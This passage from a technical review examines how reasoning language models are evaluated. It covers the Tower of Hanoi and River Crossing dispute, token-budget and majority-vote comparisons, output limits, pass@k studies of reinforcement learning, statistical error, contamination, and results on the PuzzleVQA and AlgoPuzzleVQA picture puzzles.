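Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi requires very long answers. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 disks take 82,000, which exceeds the limit. But the models failed at around 8 disks, which take about 2,600 tokens. After correcting an error in the first version, Lawsen acknowledged that the failures came well before the limit and suggested instead that the models cut their answers short. One model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

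When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. This shows that the models could produce the method, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, since such programs are a standard textbook exercise and almost certainly appeared in their training data.

In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi cases with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the models had mostly failed already on smaller puzzles. In River Crossing, accuracy collapsed at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. A model that stopped early to save space would leave a correct but unfinished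 list of moves, not one with an illegal move near the beginning.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid requiring one long answer, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, continuing each time from the resulting position. The model still began to fail at about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without finishing.

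The results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, which takes about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

#### Planning errors and slips

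The Tower of Hanoi failures could also come from slips in carrying out a known method. If a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing $t$ moves is $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per move, it would solve 73% of puzzles with 5 disks, 28% with 7 disks, 8% with 8 disks and 0.6% with 9 disks, even though it was equally good at each move in all of them. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks.

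In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this ability with a task that required no planning or recall from training. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named words one after another and asked for the running total of their numbers. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn. R1 completed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, and GPT-5 with thinking completed over 2,100.

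The study also found that the real error rate is not constant. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, standard models made more mistakes in later turns, and larger models were no less affected. Reasoning models did not have this problem. Reasoning produced one of its largest measured gains on this kind of work, even though the task was only looking up numbers and adding them.

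Sinha and colleagues conclude that Apple's researchers mistook slips in execution for an inability to reason. That explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi results fairly well, including the finding that giving models the method did not help, but it fits River Crossing badly. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would complete an 11-move solution about 90% of the time, so failure there suggests the models could not find the solution. Apple's researchers suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and therefore in the training data. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10, which a constant error rate would not predict.

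Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. If someone needs a correct list of 255 moves, a wrong answer is useless whether the model misunderstood the puzzle or made a mistake at move 40. The cause matters more for predicting what later models can do, because a small improvement in accuracy per step greatly increases the length of task a model can complete.

#### Results with later models

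Newer models can solve harder versions of such puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level, while most of the others began to fail at the third. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level.

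All six models failed the top level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. Utsho and colleagues see such sudden drops as a sign that the models match patterns instead of following a method, but the $p^t$ calculation shows that a sound method with occasional slips can also produce a sudden drop. The puzzle has no solution unless the target is a multiple of the largest number that divides both jugs' capacities. The study's checking program tests whether an answer reaches the target, but not whether the target can be reached. After the dispute over River Crossing, a level that every model fails should also be checked for a solution. The study included no standard models, so it can't show how much reasoning helped.

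The fall in thinking tokens on harder puzzles may not be a general limit of reasoning models either. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's thinking tokens rose in proportion to plan complexity, and its Blocksworld plans were close to the shortest possible. Corrêa and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more thinking tokens on disguised problems than on ordinary ones, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

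### Text scores since o1

Later reasoning models scored close to the maximum on the mathematics tests from o1's launch. In OpenAI's results for its open-weight gpt-oss models, o3 scored 95.2% on the 2024 AIME and 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, and o4-mini scored 98.7% and 99.5%. These models could use tools, so their scores are not directly comparable with o1's 74.4%. Even gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 98.7% on the 2025 contest. Each year's two AIME papers have 30 questions in total, so the 2025 gap between o3 and o4-mini is about a third of one question.

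Progress on GPQA Diamond was slower. Without tools, o3 scored 83.3% and o4-mini 81.4%, compared with 77.3% for o1. The small model gpt-oss-20b scored only 71.5%, despite its near-perfect AIME score. This gap fits o1's results, where reasoning helped most on problems that a model could work out and less on those that also required specialist knowledge.

A test on which every model scores 95% or more can't show whether one model reasons better than another. Evaluators therefore turned to harder text tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-written questions from many fields, and FrontierMath, which has original mathematics problems that extend to research level. The harder planning problems serve the same purpose, and researchers can generate new ones at any size. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat the best conventional planner, left 115 of the 360 ordinary problems unsolved.

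## Allowing for longer thinking, repeated attempts and chance

A reasoning model usually uses far more computation than the standard model it is compared with. On the contest problems in DeepSeek's tests, R1 generated about 12 times as many thinking tokens as GPT-4o generated in total. Other models might match some of R1's lead if they also generated 12 times as many tokens. A lead can also be due to chance, since some of the best-known tests have only 30 questions.

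### Plotting accuracy against tokens

The simplest remedy is to run each model at several effort settings or token limits and plot its accuracy against the average number of tokens it generated. The plot shows how accurate the models are at an equal budget and how many more tokens one needs to match the other's score. If the curves cross, the better model depends on the budget.

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, drew such curves for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They ran the model normally and in a mode they called NoThinking, where they filled its thinking block with a sentence saying that the thinking was over, so the model went straight to its solution. When a run reached the token limit, they made the model give a final answer immediately.

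With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a set of 40 contest problems, NoThinking scored 51.3% and normal thinking scored 28.9%. NoThinking stayed ahead on most tests up to about 3,000 tokens, but at about 3,500 tokens thinking had the higher pass@1. Without a token limit, thinking did better on most tests but used two to five times as many tokens. On two sets of theorem-proving problems, thinking used more than three times as many tokens and was no more accurate.

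Both modes used weights that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, so this comparison doesn't show that a standard model can match a reasoning model with equal compute. Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a standard model with the same architecture, and it scored well below both modes on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

Many models now have an official "off" setting for thinking or several effort levels, so researchers no longer need the trick with the thinking block. Some researchers have also trained models to decide whether to think. *AdaptThink* (2025) found that thinking helped notably only on hard problems, then used reinforcement learning to teach models when to use it.

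Settings from different companies are hard to compare, however. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families and found four kinds of control: a token cap at Anthropic, effort tiers at OpenAI, thinking levels at Google and an on-off switch at Together AI. The number of thinking tokens per call differed greatly between families, and the lowest setting on the Gemini model still allowed a little thinking. The horizontal axis should therefore show the tokens each model actually used, not the name of the setting. When comparing models of different sizes, the evaluator should also report the cost in dollars, because each token from a larger model takes more computation.

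### Giving the standard model more attempts

An evaluator can also let the standard model use about as many tokens as the reasoning model, by having it answer each question many times and taking a majority vote. If the reasoning model uses 12 times as many tokens per question, the standard model gets 12 attempts.

Voting helps only on questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any other. Suppose a question has two plausible answers. If the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote among 25 attempts is right 85% of the time, but if it picks the right one only 40% of the time, the vote is right 15% of the time. When the wrong answers are scattered, 40% may be enough for the right answer to win.

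Voting is therefore unlikely to explain the largest gains. Only about one in eleven of GPT-4o's answers on the 2024 AIME is right, and to match o1's 74.4%, the right answer would have to win the vote on about 22 of the 30 questions. Reasoning models also gain from repeated attempts. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score to 83% by taking a vote among 64 attempts, and to 93% by re-ranking 1,000 attempts.

When Ma and colleagues applied majority voting to both modes of their model, the difference in scores almost disappeared. With up to 3,500 tokens per attempt, NoThinking scored 46.7% on the 2024 AIME and thinking scored 43.3%. On the 2025 AIME the scores were 33.3% and 30.0%, so the modes differed by one question on each AIME. Both modes scored 77.5% on AMC 2023.

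Ma and colleagues also report that NoThinking with several parallel attempts scored slightly higher than full thinking on a set of olympiad problems, 55.8% to 54.1%, with a ninth of the latency. Latency here means the length of the longest attempt. It doesn't include the tokens used in the other attempts, so total computation didn't fall ninefold.

Majority voting is a strong baseline compared with other ways to use extra tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that repeated sampling beat two methods in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer, when all used the same number of tokens. But taking a fixed number of votes can waste much of the computation. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that always took five votes. An ideal rule for deciding when to vote would have scored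 9% to 74% higher, in relative terms, with less than a third of the computation. No real evaluator has such a rule, but the result shows that voting sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) found that voting gave two weaker reasoning models little or no improvement.

A standard model that still loses with 12 votes might have scored higher with a better method of choosing among its answers. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine standard and reasoning models and simulated further scaling. It found that the benefit of step-by-step work varied by task and shrank as problems got harder. Where extra sampling helped, the model could already produce a correct solution, but not reliably.

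Evaluators should compare models at equal token counts rather than equal numbers of attempts, because one attempt by a reasoning model may be many times as long as another. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) notes that when a rule stops a vote early, skipping half of the attempts need not save half of the tokens. Models can also use the same number of tokens in different ways. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* distinguishes lengthening one chain, sampling many complete answers, and searching among partial ones, and argues that reporting a single "budget" figure makes studies hard to compare.

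### When the output limit is too low

A low output limit biases the comparison against the reasoning model. Nie, Liu and colleagues measured this in *The Coupling Tax* (2026), using Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 grade-school math problems of GSM8K. With a limit of 512 tokens, the model scored 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on. With a limit of 256 tokens, the scores were 87.5% and 18.0%.

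Most of the loss came from unfinished answers. If $F$ is the share of answers that finish within the limit, then

$$\text{accuracy} = F \times a_{\text{finished}} + (1-F) \times a_{\text{cut off}}$$

With a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of the thinking answers finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the unfinished answers, 31.8% were also marked right, because the grading software could sometimes find the answer in the text. This gives $0.374 \times 99.0 + 0.626 \times 31.8 = 56.9$, the observed score. The 99.0% probably overstates the model's accuracy across all the problems, since easy problems tend to need fewer tokens.

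Thinking caught up only when the limit reached 2,048 tokens, although its answers then averaged 744. The limit has to fit the longest chains of reasoning, which can be much longer than the average. Harder problems need a higher limit. On MATH-500, thinking still trailed at 2,048 tokens, scoring 54.8% against 68.4%.

Nie and colleagues also conclude that the problem grows with model size, but their evidence for this is weak. At 512 tokens, the gap was 36 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 77 points for a 27-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model was from the Qwen3 family and the larger one from Qwen3.5, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had a gap of 78 points. The newer family's longer chains explain the results better than size does.

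Output limits can change which model ranks first. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GPQA, the standard model Llama 3.3 70B led the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b by 40.9% to 27.8% at 1,024 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b led by 51.0% to 50.0%, a difference of two questions. Another reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, still had not finished answering 59.7% of the questions at 4,096 tokens. That limit is about a sixth of the number of tokens OpenAI recommends reserving.

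Leaving out the unfinished answers doesn't solve the problem, because all four models finished on only 71 of the 198 GPQA questions, and those are likely to be the easier ones. It is better to raise the limit until few answers reach it, and to report how many still do. A customer with a strict limit may reasonably want the score under that limit, but that score doesn't measure how well the model can reason.

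### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

A reasoning model might score higher because reinforcement learning taught it to solve new problems, or because the training made it more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. Researchers may be able to tell which by giving the model hundreds of attempts at each problem instead of one, which isn't enough to distinguish the two.

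*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions of them trained with reinforcement learning. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six tests. Each model could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt and made up to 1,024 attempts per question.

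The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then moved ahead as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with images, which they tested with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

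A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, so average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%. But the trained model's average pass@k cannot exceed 50%, because it never solves B. The base model's average passes 50% at 18 attempts and reaches 96% at 256.

The lists of solved problems fit this account. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

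"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions its base model could already find, but creates no new ones and loses some. By contrast, the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned new methods from R1.

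The crossing is less consistent than their summary implies. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH pass@256 (%) | MATH-500 pass@1 (%) | MATH-500 pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
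| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the trained model was slightly behind the base model on one test and slightly ahead on the other, even with 256 attempts. Models trained with five other algorithms also stayed ahead of the base model on MATH-500. The narrowing became clear only with longer training.

#### Whether many attempts reward guessing

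With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. A base model that gives more varied answers would gain more from luck than a trained model that keeps repeating the same answer.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems and had at least one valid solution for 24 of them. For the AIME, they first removed 12 questions that looked easy to guess. The base model had solved seven of the hardest remaining questions, and five of the six they could judge had a valid solution. The programming results are also reassuring, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

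Judging a solution by hand is not easy, though. The paper prints two base-model solutions as correct, and one of them is for an AIME question about how many residents of a town own four kinds of item. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but the final answer of 73 is right only because the two mistakes happen to cancel out.

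Guessing probably inflates the base models' AIME scores somewhat, but it can't easily explain the programming results. Independent figures are also consistent with gains shrinking as attempts increase. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved the DeepScaleR model's score on the 2024 AIME by 9.0 points with one attempt, but by only 0.2 points with ten. They saw no general loss of variety in the trained models' answers, but ten attempts are too few to test whether base models overtake trained ones, since that usually takes more attempts.

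#### Whether a curriculum widens what a model can solve

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't use a question if the model fails every attempt at it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to address this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find those a model could barely solve or not solve at all. They then fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and applied reinforcement learning to problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times.

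Training with a curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts. The curriculum versions solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others that the starting models had solved.

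This is good evidence that training can widen the range of problems a model solves in 256 attempts, but not that reinforcement learning alone can do so. Using the stronger model's solutions is a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to add new methods. Cai and colleagues did not test using those solutions without reinforcement learning, so the two effects can't be separated.

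The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B scored 0.0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt and 23.3% with 256. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reported single-attempt scores for the same model and contest of 63% with thinking on and 24% with it off. Cai and colleagues do not give their output limit. If it was low, or if their grading software missed answers in an unexpected format, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish and present an answer. Consistent with this, ordinary reinforcement learning also raised the model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

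Cai and colleagues cite another reply, *ProRL* (2025), as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can widen the range without a teacher. The claim by Yue and colleagues therefore holds best for the short training runs and fairly small models they studied, which did not include o1 or the full DeepSeek-R1. A model may also be able to solve a problem counted as "unsolved", since its true success rate could still be as high as about 1% after 256 failures in a row.

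### How much of a score is chance

If we treat the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME as a random sample of similar questions, the standard error of a score $p$ from one run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.744 \times 0.256}{30}} \approx 0.080$$

The standard error of o1's 74.4% score is 8 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, from roughly 59% to 90%. The 65-point gap between o1 and GPT-4o is far too large to be chance. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, but its 5-point lead over o1 amounts to fewer than two questions and could easily be due to chance.

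Repeated runs reduce only part of this error. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model solves question $i$, and $R$ the number of runs. Then

$$\text{standard error}^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } p_i \text{ across questions}}{n} + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{nR}$$

Suppose a model always solves 18 of the 30 questions and solves each of the other 12 in 36% of attempts. Its average score is 74.4%. The standard error is 8.0 points with one run and 5.8 with 64. The remaining error comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

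A paired comparison removes much of that remaining error. If both models answer the same questions, an unusually easy set helps both. The evaluator can then count only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 76% on the same 500 questions. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 2.6 points, so it could well be due to chance. But if the models' results differ on only 40 questions, with A right on 30 and B on the other 10, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points and the lead is convincing. McNemar's test, which Guedes de Souza and Panisson used for their rankings, compares models using only the questions where their results differ.

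Comparing results question by question can also show that the evidence for a lead is weak. On HiToM's hardest theory-of-mind questions, Qwen3-32B answered 49 correctly only with thinking on and 39 only with it off. If thinking made no difference, the difference between these counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{49+39} \approx 9.4$, so the observed gap of 10 could easily arise by chance.

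Scores can vary widely between runs of the same model. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. Scores on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 15 points. They recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Running the same model on different computing clusters also changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

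Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical results either. In tests by Guedes de Souza and Panisson, the answers to 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and the test, went from right to wrong when the token limit was raised, even among finished answers. They attribute this to overthinking. But the limit only determines when the software stops, so at temperature zero, raising it shouldn't change a finished answer. Small differences in the computation from run to run are a more likely cause.

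### Leaked questions and published gains

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. It lets a model recall an answer instead of working it out. Old contests are especially at risk because their solutions are widely available online.

Comparing a matched pair of models reduces the problem of contamination, since both share the same pre-training, but doesn't eliminate it, because thinking may give a model more chances to recall an answer. Contamination could also affect the results of Yue and colleagues, because a base model that had seen the 2024 AIME might recall an answer once in 1,024 attempts. Their programming problems date from August 2024 to January 2025, so most are probably too recent to be in Qwen2.5's pre-training data.

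One check is to compare results on an old test and a new one. Hochlehnert and colleagues reran published models under the same conditions, ten times each on the 2024 AIME and the 2025 AIME, which was then only a few months old.

| Model | Further training | AIME 2024, before → after (%) | AIME 2025, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 |
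| FastCuRL (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| LIMR (7B) | Reinforcement learning | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | Reinforcement learning | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| OpenThinker (7B) | Imitation of written-out reasoning | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but these disappeared in the rerun. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved by 10 and 7 points on the 2024 contest but not on the 2025 one. DeepScaleR and OpenThinker improved about equally on both.

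The pattern seen with LIMR and Oat-Zero could come from leaked questions or from developers choosing settings based on scores on the 2024 contest. Hochlehnert and colleagues call it overfitting and do not show that the questions were in the training data. The 2025 contest was also harder for these models, which may have made small improvements harder to see. FastCuRL is a borderline case, because Hochlehnert and colleagues say its gain did not carry over significantly, yet it improved by 4.7 points on the 2025 contest, a little over twice the standard error from run-to-run variation.

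Contamination doesn't seem to explain every comparison. Ma and colleagues included the 2025 AIME because it was too new to be in their models' pre-training data, and found the same pattern as on older tests. By late 2026, current models may have trained on that contest, so evaluators need newer questions.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Give the exact model versions, effort settings, temperatures and output limits.
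- Report the average number of tokens per question, including thinking tokens, and the cost in dollars if the models differ in size.
- Raise the output limit until few answers reach it, and report the share that still do.
- Test the standard model with a majority vote at the same token budget.
- Compare pass@1 with pass@1, and use pass@k only where someone could recognize the right answer.
- Give both models the same tools. In *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI itself warns against comparing scores achieved with tools with scores achieved without them.
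- Run small tests at least ten times, and compare the models question by question.
- Include some questions that are newer than both models' training data.

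## OpenAI's GPT and o-series models on picture puzzles

o1 removed less than a third of GPT-4o's errors on MMMU and MathVista. Those tests also require knowledge of college subjects and mathematics, so it is hard to tell whether a model misread a picture or lacked something else. Puzzles with simple pictures and self-contained rules make the cause easier to find. Toh, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *The Jumping Reasoning Curve?*, compared OpenAI's GPT and o-series models on two sets of such puzzles. They then gave the models parts of the solution to see where they had gone wrong.

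### PuzzleVQA and AlgoPuzzleVQA

*PuzzleVQA* (Chia, Toh and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find a pattern. The researchers wrote 20 templates and had a program fill in each one 100 times to make 2,000 puzzles. One template shows a hexagon made of six colored triangles, in which opposite triangles have the same color. A question mark replaces the color of one triangle, and the model must name that color. The puzzles fall into ten categories, of which four use a single concept (numbers, colors, shapes or size) and six combine two. They need almost no outside knowledge. Given 30 minutes for a sample of 40 puzzles, 23 university students averaged 91.6%.

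AlgoPuzzleVQA tests whether a model can carry out a procedure. Ghosal, Toh and colleagues (*Are Language Models Puzzle Prodigies?*, 2024) wrote programs that generated 100 puzzles of each of 18 kinds, 1,800 in total. The picture shows the starting position and the text explains the rules. The model may have to find the fewest pushes that move a box to a flag, count the ways to finish coloring a map, or add 1 hour 40 minutes to the time on a clock. An exact algorithm computes every answer.

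The questions in PuzzleVQA and AlgoPuzzleVQA were originally multiple choice. Most have four options, some about size have three, and one kind of algorithmic puzzle has only "yes" and "no". Random guessing scores about 27% on PuzzleVQA and 26% on AlgoPuzzleVQA.

Toh and colleagues also ran an open-ended version without the options, in which GPT-4o compared each response with the correct answer. This is much easier than solving the puzzle, since the grader usually only needs to match a number, a color or a time. The researchers told the GPT models to think step by step, so these standard models also produced some visible reasoning. They didn't give the o-series models this instruction, since those models reason step by step anyway.

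### Scores without answer options

| Model | PuzzleVQA, open-ended (%) | AlgoPuzzleVQA, open-ended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, an older standard model | 38.6 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8 | 23.1 |
| o1, medium effort | 67.3 | 28.4 |
| o1, high effort | 66.2 | 32.2 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 80.3 | 45.1 |

Toh and colleagues describe a clear upward trend, with a moderate improvement from GPT-4-Turbo to GPT-4o and a significant one from GPT-4o to o1. Their PuzzleVQA scores fit that description, rising 8.2 points with GPT-4o and another 20.5 with o1 at medium effort. On AlgoPuzzleVQA, however, the second gain was smaller than the first, at 5.3 points compared with 6.6. GPT-4.1, a standard model, scored 28.6% on AlgoPuzzleVQA, the same as o1 at medium effort.

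o1's lead on PuzzleVQA is also much smaller when compared with a stronger standard model. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 63.6%, only 3.7 points below o1. OpenAI therefore achieved most of the same improvement without training the model to reason at length.

Raising o1's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its AlgoPuzzleVQA score by 3.8 points but lowered its PuzzleVQA score by 1.1. Newer reasoning models brought larger gains. On PuzzleVQA, o3 scored 77.6% at high effort, and the smaller o4-mini scored slightly higher. Even o4-mini failed more than half of the AlgoPuzzleVQA puzzles.

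o1's lead on PuzzleVQA was also very uneven. At high effort, it beat GPT-4o by 58 points on puzzles that combine numbers with shapes and by 49 points on those that combine numbers with colors. These two categories account for more than half of its average lead. In seven of the other eight, the lead was between 3 and 16 points.

The researchers estimated that o1 cost more than 750 times as much per puzzle as GPT-4o, far above the 65-fold difference Valmeekam and colleagues found for o1-preview on planning problems.

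### What answer options add

All the models scored higher on average with multiple choice, sometimes by a very large margin. On the Chain Link puzzle, o4-mini at high effort scored 77% with options and 6% without. If it had known 6% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 30%, so it must have been using the options for more than guessing.

One of o1's answers shows how this can happen. The picture shows 12 pieces of chain with 32 links in total, three of which are single links that are already open. Cutting a link takes 5 minutes and welding one shut takes 2. The model must find the shortest time needed to join everything into one loop. The best solution is to cut up the smallest pieces, which takes four cuts and then seven welds:

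$$4 \times 5 + 7 \times 2 = 34 \text{ minutes}$$

Without options, o1 answered 69 minutes, based on nine cuts and twelve welds. With the options 3, 34, 27 and 25, it chose 34 but justified it with two cuts and twelve welds, which also take 34 minutes. The two-cut count assumed that a single cut could open all eight links of a piece. Toh and colleagues suggest that o1 settled on 34 early because 69 was not an option. The grader marked the answer right although the reasoning was wrong.

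But the open-ended format can also understate a model's ability. On the Clock puzzles, o1's score fell from 83% to 6% when it wasn't given answer options. In one example, it read 2:43 as 2:45, added 1 hour 40 minutes correctly, and got 4:25 instead of 4:23. With options, it chose 4:23, since the others were hours away. Together, the scores show that o1 can usually tell roughly what time it is but can rarely read a clock to the minute.

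For the sets as a whole, we can estimate how much of the difference comes from guessing. If a model knows a share $s$ of the answers and guesses the others with a chance $g$ of being right, its multiple-choice score should be

$$s + (1 - s)\,g$$

For GPT-4o on AlgoPuzzleVQA, this gives $23.1 + 0.769 \times 26.4 = 43.4\%$, and it scored 43.6%. On PuzzleVQA, the formula gives 61.0% and GPT-4o scored 60.6%. At high effort, o1 scored 55.3% on AlgoPuzzleVQA and 79.2% on PuzzleVQA, compared with 50.1% and 75.2% from the formula. Guessing can explain GPT-4o's average gain from the options, while o1 gained 4 to 5 points more than guessing predicts. The averages hide large differences between puzzles, though. On Water Jugs, GPT-4o scored 68% with options, while the formula gives 42%.

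### Supplying the description and the rule

To find out why models failed, Toh and colleagues repeated the open-ended PuzzleVQA test with hints. They first gave the models a correct description of the picture, such as a list of the hexagon's six colors in order. They then added the rule, for example, that opposite parts have the same color, so the models only had to apply it.

The table shows the scores for o1 at medium effort and two standard models.

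| What the model received | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4.5 (%) | o1 (%) | o1's lead over GPT-4o | o1's lead over GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and question | 46.8 | 63.6 | 67.3 | 20.5 | 3.7 |
| Description added | 70.1 | 80.2 | 89.3 | 19.2 | 9.1 |
| Description and rule added | 89.8 | 92.5 | 93.6 | 3.8 | 1.1 |

The description alone removed two-thirds of o1's errors, and adding the rule raised its score by only another 4.3 points. Toh and colleagues conclude that o1's main weakness is perception. GPT-4o had trouble with both perception and finding the rule, since it gained 23.3 points from the description and another 19.7 from the rule.

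o1's lead over GPT-4o barely changed when the researchers provided correct descriptions of the pictures, but it shrank when they supplied the rule. If o1 had led mainly because it saw the pictures better, the descriptions would have removed most of its lead. Much of its advantage therefore comes from finding the rule.

The comparison with GPT-4.5 shows how misperception can hide such an advantage. The two models performed almost equally from the picture alone, so an evaluator who saw only the first row could wrongly conclude that o1 reasons hardly any better. Once both had a correct description, o1's lead more than doubled, presumably because o1 had often been reasoning from the wrong colors or sizes.

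With the rule supplied, all three models scored around 90% or more, so no model could lead by much. Relative error reductions account for this limit. o1 made 39% fewer errors than GPT-4o with the picture alone, 64% fewer with the description, and 37% fewer with both the description and the rule. It made 10%, 46% and 15% fewer errors than GPT-4.5 in the same three conditions. By this measure too, o1's advantage was greatest when the models had a correct description but had to find the rule themselves.

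In a puzzle with overlapping colored squares, o1 correctly recognized that the colors mix like paint where the squares overlap, so red and yellow make orange, and blue and yellow make green. But it misread the picture, taking the missing part to be the overlap of blue and red, and answered purple instead of red.

#### Differences between categories

In some categories, perception was not the main obstacle. The scores below are for GPT-4o and for o1 at high effort, first with the picture alone, then with a description added, and then with the rule added.

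| Category | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39.0 → 62.5 → 96.5 | 54.5 → 98.0 → 100.0 |
| Shapes | 51.5 → 63.5 → 97.5 | 54.5 → 55.5 → 100.0 |
| Numbers and shapes | 20.0 → 33.5 → 85.5 | 78.0 → 86.0 → 91.0 |
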